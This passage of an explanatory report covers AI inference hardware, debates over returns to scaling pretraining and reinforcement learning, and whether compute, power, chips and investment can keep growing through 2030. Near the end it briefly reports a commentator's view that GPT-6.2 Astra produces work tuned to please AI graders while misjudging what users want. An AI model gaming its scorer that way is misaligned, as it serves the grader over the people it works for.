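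The HC1's speed is a company claim, measured in Taalas's own laboratory. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) puts it at about ten times that of Cerebras's specialised chips, with a tenth of the power consumption. This comparison may overstate the HC1's advantage, because the chip appears to use low-precision numbers. A post by beAroundHere, *Taalas Develops ASIC Chip Running Llama 3.1 at 17,000 Tokens Per Second*, gives its precision as a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which is low enough to reduce a small model's accuracy somewhat.

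Speed of this kind could raise capability on problems whose answers are easy to check. At 17,000 tokens a second, a model can write 100 attempts of 1,000 tokens each in about six seconds, and a program can keep the one that works. But each new model needs a new chip. Users can adjust the length of text the HC1 handles and specialise its model with small sets of extra weights, but they can't replace the model. At the HC1's density, a model as large as DeepSeek V3 would need about 86 chips, and its successor would need a new set.

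This approach has gone furthest commercially. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has completed its purchase of Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, $1.4 billion of it conditional, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). iXBT reports that producing a chip for a new model takes about two months. AMD plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs but hasn't announced a product date. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes taking the idea further, with analog hardware that can run only one model.

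### How much faster the whole system becomes

A new chip usually speeds up only part of the work. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original running time spent on work the chip can speed up, and s is how many times faster the chip does that work. If p is 0.8 and s is 100, the accelerated part takes 0.008 of the original time and the rest still takes 0.2. The total is 0.208, so the whole computation runs about 4.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast chip would make it only 5 times faster.

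| Share of the work accelerated | That share runs 10 times faster | That share runs 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The same formula applies to energy, with p as the share of energy used. By this measure, designs that reduce data movement can save more than designs that only speed up arithmetic. An optical processor that still fetches its weights from conventional memory does not reduce the largest use of energy, and Lightmatter concedes that data transfer would limit overall efficiency even if the arithmetic used almost no energy. In-memory and fixed-weight chips address a larger share of the total, but they must still fetch the key-value cache from elsewhere unless they store it on the chip too.

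### Conversion, noise and training

Analog chips also add work because the rest of the system is digital. Converters have to turn each input into a voltage or a level of light and turn the results back into bits. If conversion took a tenth of the original running time, the speedup of 4.8 would drop to 3.2. Although several of them work for a company that makes analog computers, Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall", named after analog-to-digital converters, where conversion takes more energy and chip area than the analog calculation. Attention makes this worse because the number of scores to convert grows with the length of the text.

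Engineers can use less precise converters if they amplify the signal first. If a converter distinguishes 256 levels but most signals fill only a quarter of its range, amplifying them fourfold lets it register differences four times as fine. Lightmatter did something similar, at the risk of cutting off the largest values. Engineers can also keep signals analog between layers, as Microsoft does within its loop, but errors can then build up in a network with many layers.

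These errors arise because devices never hold exactly the conductance they are set to, no two devices are identical, and their conductance drifts over time. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) found that off-the-shelf language models perform worse on analog in-memory hardware than 4-bit digital versions do, because of noise and limited precision. According to *Attention Under Attack*, by Rahman and Qian, the most sensitive calculations in transformers are those that prepare the inputs to attention.

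Ulmann's team concludes that developers must train, or at least fine-tune, a model on the particular machine that will run it. That would be a serious burden for a company with 100,000 chips. Kalinin's team at Microsoft avoided this step, at least on a tiny scale. It trained its networks entirely on a digital simulation of the optical computer and transferred the weights without further calibration. The hardware gave the same answer as the simulation for 99.8 percent of the images.

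Training on analog hardware is harder than inference. The usual method sends error signals backwards through the network, and mismatched devices distort them. Equilibrium propagation avoids this by running the circuit twice, once freely and once with its outputs pushed slightly towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference in squared voltage across its own device between the two runs, so no error signal has to travel through the network. But no one has used it for anything close to a large language model.

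For now, these chips would mostly make existing models cheaper to use. Ulmann and colleagues say inference can account for more than 90 percent of the energy and cost of a widely used model, so the market is large. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is also inference, because the model has to generate attempts for a program to score. But the weights change throughout training, so chips with fixed weights won't work, and analog memory that takes time to program accurately is awkward to use.

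### Competing with GPUs that keep improving

Most of these chips also have a software disadvantage. Lightmatter's processor accepts models written with standard tools, but Microsoft's requires networks that settle to a fixed point, and the Loihi experiment used a model without matrix multiplication. A developer who adopts such a chip may have to give up the transformer and years of work on training it. The savings then matter only if the new kind of network is nearly as capable as a transformer.

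Meanwhile, conventional chips keep improving. Suppose a new chip is ten times as efficient as today's GPUs but takes five years to reach customers, and GPUs improve by 40 percent a year. By then it would be only 1.9 times as efficient as the GPUs available, which may not justify rewriting software. As AI moves from 32-bit numbers towards less precise 4-bit ones, analog calculation becomes much more efficient, but so does digital calculation.

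GPU makers are also buying or licensing ideas from their challengers. In March 2026 Nvidia introduced a system based on technology from Groq, an inference start-up, according to Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities*. AMD plans to pair Taalas's technology with its own GPUs, so unconventional hardware seems more likely to enter data centres as part of GPU systems than as a replacement for them. It could still arrive well before a useful quantum computer, especially fixed-weight chips, which need no new physics and already run a complete language model.

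## Whether returns to scale are holding up

In late 2024, journalists began declaring that scaling was dead because AI companies were reportedly getting too little from larger pretraining runs. The dispute has lasted partly because "scaling is dead" can mean that extra computation no longer lowers the loss as the scaling law predicts, that laboratories have stopped enlarging their pretraining runs, or that users no longer notice the gains. A failure of the scaling law would directly undermine the case for scaling, and so would gains that nobody can use. A pause in building larger models is weaker evidence, because developers may only have found something cheaper to do.

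### A large model that few people wanted

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, became the standard example of disappointing returns to scale. OpenAI had pretrained it with about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, its model of March 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter Transformer he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists OpenAI's prices for the model as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 15 and 10 times those of GPT-4o. A 2025 forum post, *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, says OpenAI announced within months that it would remove the model from its service for developers. The post adds that xAI's Grok 3 also disappointed people after a big increase in computation.

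The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, helps to explain the reaction. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, over 11 points more than the original GPT-4, and at its release it was the best model that didn't write out long reasoning before answering. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, scores 142.7, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5 in April. Users were right to be disappointed with GPT-4.5 compared with the other models they could buy, but their reaction is weak evidence of what the extra pretraining had achieved.

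### Whether the law still fits

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's size, training data or loss, so outsiders can only test the law indirectly. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post by the blogger tmychow, does this using Meta's Llama 3 family. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so differences in method should be small. GPT-4.5's benchmark scores match or exceed what the Llama 3 trend predicts for a tenfold increase in computation.

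The Llama models also let us compare sizes while holding the method fixed, which Hooker's examples did not. Meta trained the three models in the table on about 15 trillion tokens each. The predicted losses come from the refitted Chinchilla formula.

| Model | Training computation, in FLOP | Predicted loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.022 | 115.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.930 | 125.5 |
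| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.893 | 129.0 |

Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added 10.1 points to the index, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion added only 3.5. The formula predicts a similar decline, with the loss falling by 0.092 in the first step and 0.037 in the second, so the index rises roughly in proportion to the fall in loss. The match is only suggestive, because the formula describes DeepMind's networks and the 90 percent interval for the smallest model runs from 104 to 121. Still, the law has always implied that returns shrink with each step, and these scores don't suggest that it has failed.

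GPT-4.5 gained 11 points, more than the Llama figures would suggest for ten times the computation. But OpenAI had two more years to improve its data and methods, which could explain the difference. If a model only matches the old trend despite using newer methods, the return to computation alone might even have fallen.

### Why the largest runs paused

Until GPT-5 was released in August 2025, each new GPT model had used more training computation than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less than GPT-4.5's. That estimate leaves out experiments, and with those included, OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

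The reason was that OpenAI had a better use for the money. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, which is everything that follows it, including RL. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to a network as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more training problems than it had time to prepare, because competition was pressing it to release something.

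OpenAI was also short of chips. You estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, many of them serving users. According to Transformer, a run with 100 times GPT-4's computation would have needed 800,000 H100s, a chip then in common use, for months.

Google's account of Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, however, suggests that returns are holding up. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's technical leaders, credited the model's improvement to pretraining as well as post-training and said he saw no sign that gains were about to stop. Gemini 3 Pro's ECI score is 153.1, about seven points above the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google had released five months earlier. But Vinyals was promoting his employer's new product, and better pretraining can come from better data or a better network as well as more computation. Google did not say how much computation it used.

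The largest models of 2026 are even harder to judge. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that GPT-6 would use much more training computation than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to years of research and major investments in pretraining, RL and alignment. The newsletter Latent Space calls it the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. All this fits a return to larger training runs, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it, because there appears to be no public estimate of the training computation for Astra or any other closed frontier model of 2026.

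METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw some of Anthropic's internal evidence for an assessment it published in November 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

### Reinforcement learning, with one signal per attempt

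As pretraining growth paused, developers scaled up RL, which provides much less feedback per token. In pretraining, a passage of 10,000 tokens gives the network about 10,000 predictions to check against the actual text. In RL, a network might write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a program checks whether the final answer is right. That yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information for the whole attempt, and less when it is easy to guess in advance. If the network solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the result carries an average of 0.08 bits per attempt.

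A common method is to have the network try the same problem several times and compare each attempt with the average. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Training then makes every token in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token in the six failures less likely, with a weight of −0.25. Because all the tokens in an attempt get the same weight, training also discourages good steps in failed attempts and reinforces pointless detours in successful ones. If all eight attempts fail, the weights are all zero and the network learns nothing. With a success rate of 1 percent, this happens 92 percent of the time. Sutskever's value function would reduce this waste by scoring attempts before they end.

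Counting bits understates the value of RL, because its few signals are about whether an answer is correct, which is what developers want to improve. Much of what a network learns in pretraining is which word a particular writer happened to choose.

The most systematic public study of how RL scales is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published in October 2025 after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that success on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

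R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after training with computation C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, M is the computation at which the network has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, R₀ is 20 percent, A is 60 percent, M is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The success rate is then 40 percent after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56 percent after 10,000 and 59.6 percent after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in computation adds less than 4 points.

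Khatri's team predicted the rest of an RL run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, from its early part, so RL can be predictable too. But unlike the smooth power laws of pretraining, the RL performance curve flattens at a ceiling that may be well below perfect. The ceiling depends on the training method, the network and the problems. In the team's experiments, some methods reached higher ceilings than others, and a larger network reached a higher ceiling than a smaller one. More pretraining could therefore make later RL more productive, so it is misleading to treat the two as alternatives.

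### Inference computation, paid for with every answer

Developers can also use more computation when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published a chart of the model's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the chart shows that a hundredfold increase in inference computation raised the score from about 20 percent to about 80 percent.

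Each tenfold increase in computation raised the score by about 30 percentage points. If an answer costs 10 cents at the 20 percent level, it costs $1 at 50 percent and $10 at 80 percent, so the second 30-point gain adds $9 per answer, compared with 90 cents for the first. The gains must eventually shrink, because no score can exceed 100 percent.

A developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning on every task. Suppose $100 million of extra training and $1 of extra reasoning per task would give the same improvement. Training would be cheaper beyond 100 million tasks, and a popular model handles far more than that. A user with one very valuable problem may still prefer to pay for long reasoning.

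### Toby Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord has combined these points into a pessimistic account of recent progress. His argument, as Epoch AI reconstructs it, goes roughly like this:

1. RL helps mainly by teaching models to make productive use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for more inference to get the benefit.
2. RL gives poor returns on its own computation.
3. RL was able to grow very fast only because it started from a tiny share of training, and that growth is near its limit.
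4. Unless a new way to use computation appears, further gains will have to come from inference, where the cost recurs with every use.

The evidence for the second step is another chart from the same o1 announcement, in which a hundredfold increase in RL computation raised the AIME score from about 33 percent to about 66 percent, roughly half the slope of the inference chart. Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more RL. If the slope is not rounded to one half, the figure is about 4,300 times, so the estimate is sensitive to small differences in reading the chart. Ord found broadly similar results when he compared o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5.

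The third step is the strongest. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of the pretraining budget would match it in eight months. After that, tripling RL means nearly tripling the whole cost of training. Epoch AI said in September 2025 that the growth could not last much more than a year. RL can keep expanding as total budgets do, but it won't be able to grow a hundredfold at little expense again.

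Some pairs of models on the ECI support the first step. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by applying RL to the same pretrained network as DeepSeek V3, and R1 scores 139.7 to V3's 133.1. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The one that reasons at length scores 144.8, compared with 139.0 for the one that answers directly. Reasoning added about six points in each case, close to half a year of progress at the frontier. These comparisons can't separate the effect of RL from that of longer outputs, which is consistent with Ord's claim that the two go together.

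### Nesov on pretraining, Epoch on cost

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, had already disputed the idea that pretraining had stalled, in a comment on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*. He estimates that the largest training systems performed 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022 and 10²⁰ in 2024, and that they would reach 10²¹ in 2026. Another increase of about that size would bring them to 1.2 × 10²² in 2028, or perhaps a little later. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-4.5 covers about a third of the growth from 2022 to 2028. People also compared it with models newer than GPT-4, some of which were plausibly trained with about a third of its computation, so they were judging the effect of a threefold increase. Nesov thinks we can infer little from this about the effect of the remaining increase of 120 times or more.

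He adds that GPT-4.5 was never properly tested as a reasoning model, because long reasoning on a network that large was impractical on most of the hardware available at the time. Newer server racks, with about nine times the memory, would make it practical. This is a good reply to the claim that GPT-4.5's reception proves pretraining is exhausted. It gives less support for expecting a leap, because by the loss formula even 120 times more computation would only cut the loss above its floor by about half. It also doesn't answer Ord's argument about the cost of inference, since a larger network costs more to run per token.

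Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that the inference cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimates that this cost falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

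Developers bring the cost down by training small networks to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation), teaching models to reason more briefly, finding cheaper ways to run them and buying better chips. The effect is visible in the ECI table, where OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini nearly equalled GPT-5 seven months after GPT-5 came out, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored four points above GPT-5 within a year. Epoch AI concedes that distilled models tend to be more brittle than their scores suggest, and that below some size a network may be too small for general work, however much developers spend.

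Epoch AI responds that Ord's estimate for RL rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on the computation axis, and that the slope depends on the RL method. In one comparison on similar benchmarks, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the method Khatri's team recommends as with GRPO, a widely used alternative. This shows that better methods can raise the returns to RL, but the experiments were far smaller than the training of o1 or o3, so they don't establish what the returns are at the frontier.

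Ord and his critics are partly measuring different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, but also that much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models. OpenAI's recent models show both patterns. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra gained 6 points on its Intelligence Index over GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.5 times the price per token. Less than three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the old one on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The price per token had fallen by only 20 percent, or 60 percent for input the system had already processed, so the model must also have used fewer tokens. OpenAI chose the benchmarks, but a saving that large would be hard to explain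 if Ord's burden were permanent.

Bills are also rising for a simpler reason: people give models bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable inference scaling. A model that does a week of programming work for $20 uses more computation than one that writes a short function for 20 cents, but it may be the better bargain. The fair comparison is with what the same task used to cost, or with what a person would charge for it.

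Epoch AI's reply is more convincing about whether the cost will persist. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, users could buy up to ten times as much reasoning each year for the same money. On the o1 chart, a tenfold increase raised the score by as much as 30 points. But the saving comes mostly from better methods and chips, so it would sustain the pace of progress without showing that larger training runs are responsible for it. Prices could also rise for a time. Epoch has warned that a shortage of computation is likely if current trends continue, and that it would make the best models more expensive to use.

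### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can settle

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from all the available scores together. In its basic form, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

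where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With s at 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73 percent, and one 20 points above scores 88 percent. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-5's round number is a convention.

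The best score is not rising more slowly, as it should be if returns were collapsing. Epoch AI finds that it has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. Another Epoch AI analysis, with data to December 2025, gives about 15 points a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, or about 16 points a year. The difference from the trend is well within the uncertainty, since the interval for a recent top model is about six points wide.

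This counts against the prediction that progress would slow soon after pretraining stopped growing. It also counts somewhat against Ord's view that progress depends on a form of scaling near its end, though the slowdown he expects could still come. But it doesn't show that the returns to scale held up. Suppose, for illustration, that the index rises 10 points whenever computation multiplied by the efficiency of methods grows tenfold. If computation grows 4 times a year and efficiency 6 times, their product grows 24 times, and the index rises 13.8 points. If computation grows only 2 times and efficiency 12 times, the index also rises 13.8 points. The same straight line could therefore appear if scale matters as much as ever, or if scaling has nearly stopped and researchers are making up the difference with more efficient methods.

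Separating the two would require knowing how much computation each model used in training and in answering the test questions, and companies no longer publish the training figures for their best systems. The timing of past changes doesn't settle it either. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in the index to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out five months later, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

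Scores from late 2026 may not be directly comparable with earlier ones, because Epoch AI adopted a new statistical model for the index on 4 November. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest scores. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, staff tried those two and four other models on real tasks from their own jobs and found that none met the standard they expect of an employee.

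Some users have been unenthusiastic about the newest models too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra as mostly negative. He thinks it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it is good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. RL could plausibly cause this, since it rewards whatever the scoring program accepts. These are early impressions from people who follow AI closely. In 2025, users doubted that the larger GPT-4.5 was much more capable, whereas Mowshowitz accepts that Astra is capable but finds that capability hard to use.

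## Whether computation, power and data can keep growing

The case for scaling depends on developers obtaining much more computation every year, which requires chips, electricity and money. Pretraining also requires text. Any of these could run short even if the returns to scale hold up.

### A forecast from 2024

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, written for Epoch AI, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) asked whether training computation could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. They looked for technical limits and mostly set aside whether anyone would choose to pay for that growth. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

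| Constraint | Supply they expected by 2030 | Largest training run it would allow, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | GPU systems like those of 2024 | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

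Latency limits training because a network's layers have to run one after another, and so do the training steps, so past a certain point adding chips no longer shortens training. Sevilla and colleagues expected power to become scarce first, then chips.

Their estimate for power started from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and drew 27 MW during training. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. They expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last 3 times as long, which spreads the energy over more time. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW.

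The assumed growth rate has held up so far. Epoch AI now estimates that training computation has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times what GPT-4 used 28 months earlier, or growth of 4.0 times a year. The forecast for 2030 is 400 times larger than Grok 4's total, and developers would reach it in late 2029 at the same rate. But the public evidence stops with Grok 4, so the forecast has been tested only for its first year.

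### Data centres and the grid

Data centres are easier to track than training runs because they show up in satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data centre, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. A training run that used the whole site for nine months, at an average of 40 percent of that speed, would take about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 28 times the training compute of Grok 4. On the same assumptions, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 21 million H100 equivalents, or about 11 million at 8-bit precision.

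The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Announced plans point to slower growth. The largest site Epoch lists for the next two years, Meta's Hyperion, is due to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months. The list may be missing some sites, since Epoch's database covers an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computation.

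The low end of the 2024 study's range for power at a single site in 2030 was 1 GW, and the largest sites are already close to that. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the first 5 GW site would open in late 2028.

Getting connected to the grid is often harder than finding a power station. A utility must first check whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and building new ones can take longer than building a gigawatt data centre, which takes roughly two years. Some companies have tried to avoid the wait by taking power directly from a plant next door. In 2024 Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but two utilities wanted to limit it to 300, arguing that the arrangement avoided the shared costs of the grid. Federal regulators rejected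 an increase above 300 megawatts that November, and Amazon later agreed with the plant's owner to take the power through the grid instead.

Developers can also build their own gas or solar plants. Sevilla and colleagues thought this would take three to five years from the decision to build, and that the power infrastructure would cost about 40 percent as much as the GPUs it supplied. A company willing to pay that much can probably get the electricity, so power seems more likely to delay growth than to cap it. Linking several sites would also help, and Sevilla and colleagues expected the data connections between them to be fast enough.

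### Chips and the memory beside them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had tripled in a year, so the equivalent of about 13 million H100s was sold in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023.

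That pace would be more than enough for the 2030 forecast. If sales grow 2.5 times in 2026, to 33 million H100 equivalents, and then stay flat, the world will still have bought about 150 million by the end of 2029. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 21 million, or 14 percent of the total, which is within the 10 to 40 percent that the 2024 study assumed one company could gather. This calculation ignores chips that wear out. It also assumes that a developer can spare that many chips from other work, whereas an earlier estimate by Epoch AI divided AI's power demand about equally between training, experiments and serving users.

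Memory could hold these sales back. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside it. The 2024 study had already identified this memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor as the bottlenecks in chip production. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. They also make ordinary computer memory, so more supply for AI can mean less for everyone else. In December 2025 Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers. A new memory factory takes years to build, so the shortage can't end quickly.

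Rising prices are another sign that computation is scarce. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 percent so far that year. Its *AI scaling* lists a finding from the same month that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Chips better suited to inference ease the shortage somewhat. Epoch AI reported in November that the capacity to run AI agents, measured by memory and communication as well as arithmetic, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

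### The money

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts combined capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from at least $640 billion in their January plans. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late, so supply rather than money limited its spending in that case.

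After the October results, the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in a day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) described investors' patience as wearing thin. Google, Meta and Amazon had each spent more than their businesses brought in. Their combined shortfall was $45.2 billion, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

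None of this has reduced the plans so far. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter, and the company says it can't meet demand. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about 1.6 times this year's plans. That would leave them about $163 billion short of cash for the year and dependent on lenders and shareholders who have just become more nervous.

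### What it would take to sustain the trend

Growth in training computation is the product of three growth rates: the value of the chips used for the run, the performance that each dollar of chips buys, and the length of the run. Epoch AI puts growth in performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by 1.4 times a year since 2020. For computation to grow 5 times a year, the value of the chips must therefore grow 2.4 times:

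2.4 × 1.49 × 1.4 ≈ 5

This fits Epoch's separate estimate that the cost of a training run grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. The cost depends on both the chips and how long the run uses them, and 2.4 × 1.4 is about 3.4.

Making training runs longer will soon stop helping. A developer who starts early has to use older chips and methods, so a run can be too long. If better chips, better methods and bigger budgets together made a month of training 3.8 times as productive each year, an 18-month run would achieve about a quarter less than a nine-month run that finished on the same day. Epoch AI also puts the useful limit at about nine months and expects developers to reach it around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, the value of the chips would have to grow 3.4 times a year to keep computation growing 5 times a year.

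The table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year for two more years, reaching 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2027. A run of that size would need all of Colossus 2 for about eight months. After mid-2027, the table assumes that run length stays fixed and performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year.

| Yearly growth in the value of the chips after mid-2027 | Yearly growth in training computation | Largest run in mid-2030, in FLOP | Value of the chips in 2030, if $50 billion in 2027 |
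|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times | 5.0 times | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | $1.9 trillion |
| 2.4 times | 3.6 times | 5.7 × 10²⁹ | $690 billion |
| 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | $250 billion |
| No growth | 1.5 times | 4.1 × 10²⁸ | $50 billion |

The 2024 forecast could therefore still come true if growth slowed a lot. Growth of 1.7 times a year is about what the big technology companies have managed recently. Continuing the fivefold trend until 2030 would be far harder, because a single training run would then need chips worth more than twice what the four companies plan to spend on everything this year.

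AI developers have kept up the faster pace so far by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computation is quadrupling every year at Anthropic, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and tripling at OpenAI. The two companies together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their computation every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Fourfold growth would then require total AI spending to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy.

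Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the main trends to continue until 2030, but lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons for a slowdown. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, expects training computation to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. That is close to the table's bottom row, where each tenfold increase takes about four times as long as under the current trend. The two forecasts differ mainly over when investors will stop paying for faster growth. Investors' decisions are more likely than a physical limit to determine the growth rate before 2030.

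### How much text there is

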